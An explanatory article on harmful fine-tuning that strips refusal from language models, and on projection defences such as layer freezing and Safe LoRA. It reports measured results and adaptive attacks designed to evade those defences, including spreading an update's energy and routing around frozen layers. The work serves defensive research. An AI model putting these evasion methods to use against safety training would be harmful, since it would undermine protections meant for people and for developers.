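# Can projection keep a language model safe against adaptive harmful fine-tuning?

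## Fine-tuning, refusal and projection

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for one job, such as answering a company's customers or turning questions into database queries. By then, developers have normally given the model safety training, which teaches it to decline requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that undoes this and makes the model comply with harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended it, and a handful of examples can be enough.

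Fine-tuning changes a model's weight matrices, and some directions of change affect refusal more than others. One family of defences uses projection to remove selected directions from the change and keep the rest. These defences aim to let the model learn its new task while still refusing harmful requests. It is not yet clear whether an attacker can choose training data, or a training objective, that weakens refusal through the directions the defence keeps.

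### How safety training produces refusal

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and safety training shifts the probabilities of those tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate written refusals of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards or penalises the model's own replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.

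Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful test instructions. They then tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. The opening words therefore account for most of the safety, and ordinary safety training puts little pressure on later tokens. Human writers rarely produce examples that start to help and then refuse, and under RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different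 opening. Other training methods can affect later tokens more. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

Refusal also appears to depend on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several findings of this kind. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the model's internal vectors governs refusal. Other researchers traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and others claim that one neuron is enough to bypass it. Several of these studies distinguish recognising a harmful request from refusing it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report some support for this distinction in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. After an attack had removed refusal, a simple classifier they had trained on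 the original models' internal vectors could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. However, base models without safety training separate the same prompts almost as well, which weakens this evidence. If refusal does depend on a few directions, protecting them is an obvious thing to try.

### What fine-tuning does to a weight matrix

At each layer, the model multiplies an activation x, the vector that enters the layer when the model processes a token, by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, and ΔW is the update. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the supervised objective as a search for the change Δθ to all the weights θ that minimises

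−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the standing instruction to the model, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the reply that the training example supplies. No term in the sum rewards the model for keeping anything it could do before.

Training approaches the minimum in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) derives the gradient with respect to W for one token as δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the layers above. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so a training example can change a layer's weights only along the directions of its own activations.

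Most of the experiments on projection use the method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which takes less memory and computation than updating whole matrices. It keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so the layer outputs W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The inner dimension of the product is its rank. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even on GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide. After training, anyone who holds the weights can add BA into W₀ or subtract it again.

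A small amount of harmful fine-tuning is enough to remove refusal. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, which raised the share of test instructions whose answers received the most harmful grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. Newer open models are also vulnerable. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on six models from four families, and a hundred harmful examples lowered refusal from at least 0.91 to at most 0.06 on every model. Five examples were enough on Llama-3.1-8B, but ten were too few on two of the other models.

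The shallowness of safety training explains much of this. In a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Loss and gradient were largest on the first tokens of the reply, where refusals occur. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated its refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves drifted.

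### Projection and null space in two dimensions

A projection is a linear operation that keeps the part of a vector or matrix lying in a chosen subspace and deletes the rest. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the dangerous directions, the dangerous part of a vector v is UUᵀv, and a defence keeps v − UUᵀv. The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that the matrix sends to zero. A projection defence can use this by collecting a layer's input activations from a sample of harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X, then allowing only weight updates ΔW that satisfy ΔW X = 0. This leaves the layer's output on those prompts unchanged.

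In a layer with two inputs and one output, the update is a pair of numbers. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation (3, 4), and fine-tuning produces the update (2, 1). That update shifts the output on the harmful prompt by 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. The unit vector along the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the update's component along it is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2, or (1.2, 1.6) as a vector. Subtracting this vector from the update leaves (0.8, −0.6), which shifts the output on the harmful prompt by 0.8·3 − 0.6·4 = 0.

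On an ordinary customer's activation, say (5, 0), the original update shifted the output by 10 and the projected one shifts it by 4, so some of the learning is kept. On a second harmful prompt that was missing from the sample, with activation (4, 3), projection reduces the shift from 11 to 1.4. Adding this prompt to the sample would remove the remaining shift, but (3, 4) and (4, 3) together span the whole plane, so the only permitted update would be zero and the model could learn nothing from the customer's data.

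The same constraint applies to real layers, which have thousands of dimensions. Activations from many prompts touch nearly every direction to some degree, so an exact null space may be tiny or empty. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) shows the usual workaround, which is to compute XXᵀ, find the directions in which the sampled activations have little energy, and treat those as an approximate null space. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) notes that such a product has the same null space as the activations themselves, so it can be used in their place. The cut-off for "little energy" is a matter of judgement, and a looser one leaves more room to learn but also lets fine-tuning change the layer's outputs on harmful prompts more.

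The same arithmetic applies to a single training example. A token with activation z has the gradient δzᵀ, and the projection leaves a surviving gradient of δ(z − UUᵀz)ᵀ. In the two-dimensional case, training on the activation (3, 4) leaves none of the gradient, training on (4, 3) leaves 28% of its length, and training on (5, 0) leaves 80%. An attacker therefore wants examples whose activations lie far from the protected ones and whose surviving gradient still pushes the model towards compliance on prompts outside the sample.

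The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues kept each new update orthogonal to the directions on which the network's outputs for earlier tasks depended. Saha and colleagues later computed such directions from the activations.

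### Where a projection can act

The crudest way to project an update is to restrict which parameters can change. Freezing a layer removes every component of the update that would change that layer's weights, so it is a projection along the coordinate axes. The defender has to decide which layers matter and control the training run.

A defence can also subtract the dangerous part of the gradient before each training step. Farajtabar and colleagues proved that this does not stop learning. If g is the gradient and g̃ is the part that remains, then ⟨−g̃, g⟩ = −‖g̃‖², so a small enough step along −g̃ still lowers the new task's loss unless g̃ is zero. They meant this as reassurance for the learner, but it applies equally to an attacker, whose loss also keeps falling as long as g̃ is not zero.

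The strength of the protection depends on how the directions are obtained. The condition ΔW X = 0 preserves the layer's outputs on the sampled inputs exactly, however large the update grows, provided the activations reaching the layer stay as they were in the sample. Directions taken from a loss gradient protect only to first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions for the reverse purpose, to protect a model's general ability from safety training. Its method relies on the approximation L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨g, Δθ⟩, which is accurate only for small changes, so it recomputes the directions periodically as training moves the weights.

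The defender can also apply the projection after training. Training runs without restriction, and the defender then subtracts the original weights from the new ones and deletes part of the resulting update. In the version that Lee and colleagues study, the defender needs both sets of weights but never sees the attack data. When the defender instead projects each gradient during training, every later step starts from a model that already lacks the forbidden component, so ordinary training tends to find whatever other way exists to fit the data. A projection applied only at the end doesn't affect ordinary training, so an attacker has to anticipate it to get around it.

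### What the attacker controls

In a closed fine-tuning service, users submit data and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume this arrangement in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. In their setting, the user chooses only the examples, while the provider can filter the data, alter the algorithm and set every training parameter.

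Some services give users a little more control. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's service in 2023, it let users set the number of passes over the data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten identity-shifting examples, which contain no openly harmful content and teach the model a new, fully obedient persona. The model gave the most harmful grade of answer on 7.3% of test instructions after three passes and on 87.3% after ten. An attacker who can also set the learning rate or the rank of the adapter has more options.

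Once a provider releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and train them with their own code, and the provider no longer has control. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that the attacker then chooses the data, objective, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. The attacker is limited mostly by money, so *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) models the attacker as having a fixed compute budget.

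Huang and colleagues describe a dataset by its harmful fraction p, which might exceed zero for two reasons. A customer may fail to filter data gathered in the course of business, which they think is the more common case, or someone may upload harmful examples on purpose, perhaps to make the provider liable for the answers. Someone who does this on purpose can choose p, so a defence that works only while p is small may work well for careless customers but do nothing against a determined one. Refusal can also weaken at p = 0, when the data are benign-looking, meaning ordinary or selected harmless examples.

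*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge of the defence as something an attacker may or may not have, separate from access to data or weights. A fixed attack uses the same data and training whether or not a defence is present. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses data, objective or training length to defeat it. Someone who controls only the data can still adapt by searching for examples whose gradients stay large after projection. Success against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand adaptive ones. Lee and colleagues point to the history of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, where defences that had looked sound failed once the attacker knew about them.

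### Measuring refusal and harm

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines. Attack success rate and harmful score both refer to the share that gets a harmful answer, but papers measure harmfulness differently, so their figures can seldom be compared directly. Huang and colleagues found that some papers used a moderation model to flag answers, others asked GPT-4 to grade them from 1 to 5, and others searched them for fixed strings. Qi and colleagues' "harmfulness score" is an average grade, whereas their "harmfulness rate" counts only answers graded 5.

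Estimating harm from a model's refusal rate can overstate or understate it. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful prompts twice, once by matching the opening against a list of refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 replies, roughly one in ten. Of these, 8,917 contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard still rated them safe. Some of them restate the request and then remark that it is illegal, which gives an attacker nothing. The other 736 opened with a refusal phrase but had content that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

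A model can also score well on refusal without being useful. One of the repairs Lee and colleagues tried restored refusal of harmful prompts to 0.98, but the repaired model also refused 66% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Papers on defences usually report accuracy on the customer's task as well, since a projection that deletes the whole update would preserve refusal but teach the model nothing. Attackers also need the model to remain useful. *A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. It tracks these with separate losses on harmful replies and ordinary tasks.

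## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

Freezing is the simplest projection a defender can apply, because it deletes a chosen layer's whole gradient. The defender doesn't have to choose directions within a layer or set a threshold for low energy, but the frozen layers learn nothing from the customer's data. The method works only if particular layers carry refusal and training the other layers cannot remove it.

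### How researchers located the safety layers

The first half of that assumption has good support. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, a 2024 study, removing the small parts of a model most critical to safety raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on the model's general ability. But freezing those parts protected the model against only minor changes. The study suggested that fine-tuning might create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

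Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for whole layers instead. According to seminar slides by Gahyun Baek, they gave each model pairs of prompts and measured, layer by layer, how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. Some pairs contained two ordinary questions, and others contained an ordinary question and a malicious one. A clear gap in similarity between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. Comparison with base versions of the models suggested that safety training produced the gap.

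To find the edges of the band, they scaled up the weights of a candidate range of layers and measured how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Scaling up layers that matter for safety increased refusals, while adding an irrelevant layer to the range weakened the effect. These tests placed the band at layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

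Their defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes this band and trains everything else. Li, Yao and colleagues report that it preserves much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation. According to Lee and colleagues, the evaluation used ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, which train a model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Baek also lists a test on harmful data. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Baek mention an attacker who knew which layers were frozen.

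Later work has also placed refusal in the middle of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it mainly to the MLP weights of the middle layers. (MLP blocks process each token separately, while attention blocks combine information across tokens.)

### Finding where refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues tested whether a region located in this way can be defended. They used six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (which other developers built from Llama 3.1), OLMo-2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They attacked each model by training rank-16 LoRA adapters on its attention matrices with 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples from a public dataset. They ran each attack with three random seeds, which changed the training examples, the training order and the adapter's starting values. They measured the refusal rate from the opening phrase of each reply and counted only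 fluent replies.

To locate the damage, they ran the original model and the attacked model on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's output with the original model's, both while it processed the prompt and at every token of the reply. The attacked model's later layers then continued from that output. If refusal returned, the changes in those later layers weren't enough to prevent it.

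Refusal returned abruptly as this patch moved deeper into the network. On Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate was at most 0.05 with the patch at layer 12, 0.77 to 0.91 at layer 15, and at least 0.90 at layer 18. The recovery point is the shallowest measured layer where refusal reached half its maximum, which here was layer 15.

In a control experiment that took the clean state from an unrelated harmless prompt, refusal never rose above 0.10, so the patch probably did not cause refusal merely by disrupting the model. However, the recovery point depended on the attack as well as the model. On every model, it lay deeper after an attack with 100 examples than after one with the smallest number that had removed refusal.

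### Repeating the attack with those layers frozen

The patching result suggests freezing every layer up to the recovery point as a defence. Lee and colleagues froze these layers in each model and trained only the layers above them. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to between 0.00 and 0.04 on all six models, about as low as without the freeze. The table shows the recovery point and the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, each with and without the freeze. Ranges cover the three seeds.

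| Model | Layers frozen | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, with freeze | Recovery point, no freeze | Recovery point, with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 19 | 22–23 |
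| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 36–40 | 43 |

Freezing more than half of a network could weaken an attack simply by leaving it fewer weights to change. A control experiment therefore froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of each network. Refusal collapsed in the control too, but the unsafe rate usually stayed close to that of the unrestricted attack. The lower unsafe rates in the table are therefore mostly due to which layers were frozen.

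LoRA did not cause the failure. When they repeated the Llama experiment with full fine-tuning, refusal was still at most 0.01. On the same four models, they also froze the bands of layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published and trained everything else on harmful examples. Refusal fell from more than 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.19. They could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four models.

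The attacker in these experiments used the same data and objective as in the unrestricted attack, and ordinary training was enough to bypass the freeze. A more sophisticated attacker might do better.

### Why the recovery point is not a place to defend

Patching a layer can restore refusal even when freezing that layer would not preserve it. Suppose refusal depends on a signal that passes through a lower layer and then an upper one. Each layer multiplies the signal by a gain, and the model refuses if the product of the gains is above 0.5. Both gains start at 1. Harmful training lowers each to 0.6, so the product is 0.36 and the model complies.

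Putting the lower gain back to 1 raises the product to 0.6, and refusal returns. The patching test would point to the lower layer. But if the defender freezes that layer at 1 before the attack, training can lower the upper gain to 0.36, which gives the same product as the original attack. The patch showed only that this change to the upper layer was too small to remove refusal by itself, and training can make a larger one.

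The same thing happened on Llama-3.1-8B. In the patching test, the model refused when its upper layers received a clean state, even though the unrestricted attack had changed those layers too. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the upper layers also received a clean state, but the model complied because training had fitted the harmful data through those layers alone. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, up to layer 27, the update's total size fell to 0.55 times its size in the unrestricted attack, while its average size per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times.

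A recovery point above the frozen layers is partly inevitable, because the two models are identical below the boundary and a patch there changes nothing. The experiments with different boundaries are more informative. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the recovery point at 15. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to 27 or 28, about ten layers above the boundary, so the damage had not simply shifted to the nearest unfrozen layer. A reverse patch copied the attacked model's state into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced the original model's refusal rate from at least 0.93 to 0.00, whereas copying in the state of a model trained on harmless data left it at 0.70 or more.

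The upper layers can cancel refusal because the refusal signal has to pass through them to affect the reply. In the original models, deleting the refusal direction in the final layer alone eliminated refusal. The model may well detect harmful requests in its middle layers, but an attacker can also target any later layer that can cancel the refusal signal.

Attackers seem to have just as much freedom in which kind of weight they change. The LoRA attacks in the table removed refusal by training only the attention matrices. Freezing every MLP weight would not have stopped them, even if *Localizing Safety Alignment* is right that refusal depends mainly on MLP weights.

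Researchers had met a similar problem when editing facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a related technique that finds where a model carries a fact while processing a sentence. It found that the layer identified by causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. Knowing where information passes through a model is therefore not enough to know where a change to the weights will alter the output. Defenders have a harder task than editors because they have to rule out every layer where a harmful change would work, rather than find one layer where a change works.

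### Where freezing does help

Freezing reduced harm more than the refusal rates alone indicate. On all six models, the attack produced fewer unsafe answers with the freeze than without it. Across 1,800 replies from the frozen models, the share that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. These replies were fluent, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. However, on five of the six models, about half or more of the answers were still unsafe.

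With fewer harmful examples, freezing also preserved refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, five examples reduced refusal to at most 0.05 without the freeze, but it stayed at 0.91 to 0.96 with it. As a control, freezing the same number of layers at the other end gave only 0.16 to 0.24, so the choice of layers mattered. Llama's protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept refusal at 0.95 or higher after 25 examples. Tulu and Qwen kept part of theirs, between 0.21 and 0.60.

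Leaving only the top one or two layers of the network writable was more effective on two models. OLMo-2-7B kept a refusal rate of 0.33 to 0.50 with two writable layers and 0.66 to 0.73 with one. OLMo-2-13B kept 0.71 to 0.78 with two. With one, it kept at least 0.90, and Llama Guard rated none of its answers unsafe. On the other four models, the refusal rate still fell to 0.13 or lower.

Losing refusal did not always make a model useful to an attacker. Qwen with one writable layer refused at most 10% of harmful prompts, but no more than 3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 45% to 62% of Llama's. Lee and colleagues never used more than 100 harmful examples, so these results don't show whether a longer attack would succeed where this one failed.

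The position of the writable layers matters too. When only the bottom four layers could change, refusal fell to at most 0.32 on every model, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. The bands that Li, Yao and colleagues published all begin at layer 6 or higher, so freezing them leaves those four layers writable. A defender would do better to freeze from the bottom up, but that leaves less of the network for the customer's task, and one or two writable layers may be too few if the task is demanding.

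The most realistic test for a provider is a dataset that mixes harmful examples with useful ones. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples with layers 0 to 17 frozen. When 5% of the examples were harmful, refusal stayed between 0.74 and 0.92, compared with at most 0.10 without the freeze. The model still learned most of the task. Its average loss on unseen reference answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 in unrestricted training. When 15% of the examples were harmful, refusal dropped to between 0.08 and 0.14, and at 35% it was at most 0.04. The task loss barely changed, so a provider who monitored only task performance would not notice the drop in refusal.

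Freezing therefore helps with accidental contamination but does little against deliberate attacks, and even its benefit in the accidental case may depend on the size of the dataset. Every mixture contained 100 examples, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters. The results are consistent with the number mattering, since five harmful examples in a mixture did about as little damage as five alone. *Safety Anchor* (2026) also found that defences that work on the parameters weakened markedly as the harmful share rose from 5% to 30%, but that comparison doesn't settle the question either. If the number matters, a customer with 10,000 examples could lose the protection when only 25 of them, or 0.25%, are harmful.

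## Safe LoRA: projecting the finished update

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lets training run without restriction and then edits the finished update. Every layer can therefore keep part of what it learned, whereas freezing fixes in advance which weights training may change. The method is designed for LoRA adapters and needs only the weights of the safety-trained model and an unaligned version of the same model, with no data or further training. The idea is that the difference between the two models shows which directions in weight space are related to safety, and that an update confined to those directions will leave refusal intact.

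### How the method chooses what to keep

For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, the defender first computes the alignment matrix

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

For Llama-2, W_aligned comes from the chat model and W_unaligned from the base model. Hsu and colleagues also tried an unaligned model made by fine-tuning on harmful samples. The results were nearly the same, so they use base models by default, which most developers of open models publish.

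The defender then builds an operator from V,

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the update by C gives CΔW, in which the directions that safety training changed most carry the most weight. A cosine similarity measures how far this differs from the original update:

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖).

The similarity score compares ΔW and CΔW as if each were one long vector, and equals 1 when they point the same way. CΔW replaces ΔW only if the similarity falls below a threshold τ. The similarity can't be negative, so τ = 0 leaves every update unchanged, while τ = 1 replaces nearly all of them. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that low similarity makes fine-tuning unsafe, and they use the threshold to leave the other updates unchanged for the customer's task.

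Multiplying the update from the left restricts what it can add to a layer's output, for any input activation. The null-space condition ΔW X = 0 instead constrains the input side, keeping the layer's output unchanged on the sampled harmful prompts. Safe LoRA gives no such guarantee for any prompt, so its protection depends on whether changes along V's main directions are safe. There is reason to doubt this, because V contains all the weight changes that turned the base model into a chat assistant, including those for ordinary instruction following. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the main directions of such differences amplify useful behaviour as well as safe behaviour.

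### Why the published operator is not a strict projection

Applying a true projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. C lacks this property because it also rescales the update. It multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th principal direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of V, the amount by which V stretches that direction.

Suppose V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and 0.3. Its norm is 0.5, so C multiplies the first component of an update by 0.32 and the second by 0.18. Applying C again would shrink them to about 0.10 and 0.03 of their original size. Doubling V would also double C, even though the directions are the same. The cosine similarity doesn't depend on this scaling, so the scaling changes how large the replacements are but not which updates the method replaces.

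Hsu and colleagues started from a strict projection, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and offered C as an approximation that is about 250 times faster to compute. But the two can behave very differently. In the example, V spans the whole plane, so Ĉ is the identity and removes nothing. Ĉ is also the identity for any square, invertible V, and the matrices they adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. Yet they report that after training on purely harmful data, Ĉ lowered the average harmfulness grade from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale of 1 to 5, almost as low as the 1.055 they got with C, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity. Rounding errors from inverting a nearly singular matrix are one possible explanation. C mostly shrinks the update, more so in the directions where V is weak, and removes little of it outright.

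### Results on openly harmful data

The first test used 100 openly harmful examples and no other data. Hsu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal keyword, and they projected every adapted matrix. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary LoRA training raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 95.76%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.03%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 7.27% to 94.85% and fell back to 6.36%. With Safe LoRA, the Llama-2 model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a graded test of general conversation, compared with 6.31 for the original model. However, discarding the adapter would have worked just as well, because training on purely harmful data produces nothing worth keeping.

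A second test, closer to what a provider faces, mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA projected seven of Llama-2's adapted matrices, about 11% of the total, and attack success fell from 45.45% to 8.79%. Training had raised the word overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries from 34% to 50.66%, and the projection lowered it only to 49.79%. Safe LoRA had to project about 35% of Llama-3's matrices, which cut attack success from 20.61% to 10.30%. Gemma remained much more vulnerable after projection, with attack success falling from 93.33% to 32.42% and word overlap from 49.95% to 46.49%.

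Safe LoRA also held attack success at around 10% when half of the data was harmful. But Hsu and colleagues projected more matrices as the harmful share rose, from 7 at 10% to 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. A provider doesn't know the harmful share, so it would have to choose the number of matrices some other way.

None of these attacks adapted to the defense, and neither did the backdoor attack on refusal in Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security. There, Safe LoRA lowered attack success on four of the five models tested and made none less safe, but attack success stayed high on every model except Qwen.

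### Comparing projection with plain shrinking

If C mostly shrinks the update, simply scaling the update down might work as well. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Their main version of the operator divides VVᵀ by σ₁², so the update's component along V's strongest direction keeps its full size and the other components are multiplied by (σᵢ/σ₁)². For the diagonal matrix above, the factors would be 1 and 0.56. As a control, they multiplied each original update by a single number so that its norm matched that of the projected update, which left its direction unchanged.

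Two ordinary attacks used 100 harmful examples each. The longer one trained all seven weight matrices in each layer, and the shorter one trained only the four attention matrices. Both reduced refusal to zero. Projection at τ = 1 restored it to 0.88–0.96 after the longer attack and 0.80–0.94 after the shorter one. Shrinking alone restored it to 0.48–0.78 after the longer attack and 0.28–0.70 after the shorter one.

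The alignment directions therefore carry useful information about ordinary attacks. But much of the repair, and on some runs most of it, came simply from making the update smaller. Hsu and colleagues could not have seen this from their comparisons, which were with other defences.

### Removing the largest singular directions

Lee and colleagues also studied a repair that needs no unaligned model. It uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update into rank-one pieces ordered by size, then deletes the two largest. An update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such pieces.

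Safe LoRA initially worked well against short attacks on the attention matrices. It restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00 on four models, whereas deleting two random directions never raised refusal above 0.26. The random directions held less of the update's energy (its squared norm) than the directions Safe LoRA removed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of directions mattered. The repaired models also refused few harmless prompts.

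On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. Refusal recovered to only 0.74 of its original level when the attack trained all seven matrices, and to 0.35 when it also ran for eight passes over the data instead of three. The longer training concentrated slightly more of the update's energy in its two largest directions, but it also made the whole update larger, and what remained after the deletion was enough to suppress refusal.

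The spread attack also changed the training objective, which still rewarded harmful answers but now penalised updates that concentrated their energy in one direction. This spread the update almost evenly over all 16 available directions, with only 15% of its energy in the top two, compared with about 60% in an ordinary attack. Deleting two directions therefore changed little, and after the repair refusal stayed at 0.00 and Llama Guard still rated 94% to 98% of the answers unsafe. The size of the surviving update doesn't fully explain this failure. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, it was only about half as large as what remained of the longer ordinary attack, where refusal recovered to between 0.26 and 0.66. A user who can only submit data to a closed service can't add such a penalty, although someone training released weights can.

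In the projected attack, the attacker repeatedly deleted the two largest directions from the update during training, to force the model to learn compliance without them. The attack removed refusal in two of three runs, but the repair then brought refusal back to 0.72–0.94. Training had apparently built up new dominant directions, since the top two still held 41% of the update's energy. In a single run that deleted four directions at a time, the attack failed and refusal stayed at 0.96. Repeated deletion might therefore be useful as a defence during training, but this was only one run, and the attacker was not also trying to spread the update across more directions.

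A defender might try to detect updates that the repair can't handle. Lee and colleagues built a detector that estimates how many directions effectively share an update's energy, then divides that number by the adapter's rank. They calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 5% false alarms. It easily caught the spread attack, which scored about 0.97, while no harmless adapter scored above 0.554. Varying the strength of the penalty about 300-fold never brought the attack's score below 0.80.

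The detector did much worse on less unusual attacks. The repair failed on 14 of 26 attacks that had removed refusal, and the detector flagged only three of those 14, all spread attacks. It missed one projected attack and ten ordinary fine-tunes that had merely been trained for longer. These fine-tunes had spectra that looked just like those of harmless adapters.

### Safe LoRA against the two adaptive attacks

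Lee and colleagues then applied the Safe LoRA-style projection to the same attacks. The table gives refusal rates and their ranges across three seeds (two for the projected attack).

| Attack | No repair | Projection, τ = 0.5 | Projection, τ = 0.7 | Projection, τ = 1 | Plain shrinking to the τ = 1 norm | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ordinary attack | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.02–0.36 |
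| Shorter ordinary attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Spread attack | 0.00 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.44–0.78 |
| Projected attack | 0.02–0.06 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| *Share of the update's norm left* | 1.00 | 0.28–0.79 | 0.17–0.31 | 0.08–0.17 | 0.08–0.17 | 0.42–0.46 |

At τ = 1, neither adaptive attack defeated the projection, but plain shrinking did exactly as well, so the alignment directions contributed nothing. Shrinking alone had already restored refusal to about the original model's level of 0.92 to 0.96, which left them little room to help. The updates from both adaptive attacks were probably easy to shrink away because they were small, with norms a little over a third of the longer ordinary attack's.

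At τ = 0.5, the spread attack left refusal at 0.02 to 0.06. Both ordinary attacks did at least as much damage at this threshold, so adapting gave the attacker no advantage. At τ = 0.7, the spread attack was easier to repair than either ordinary attack.

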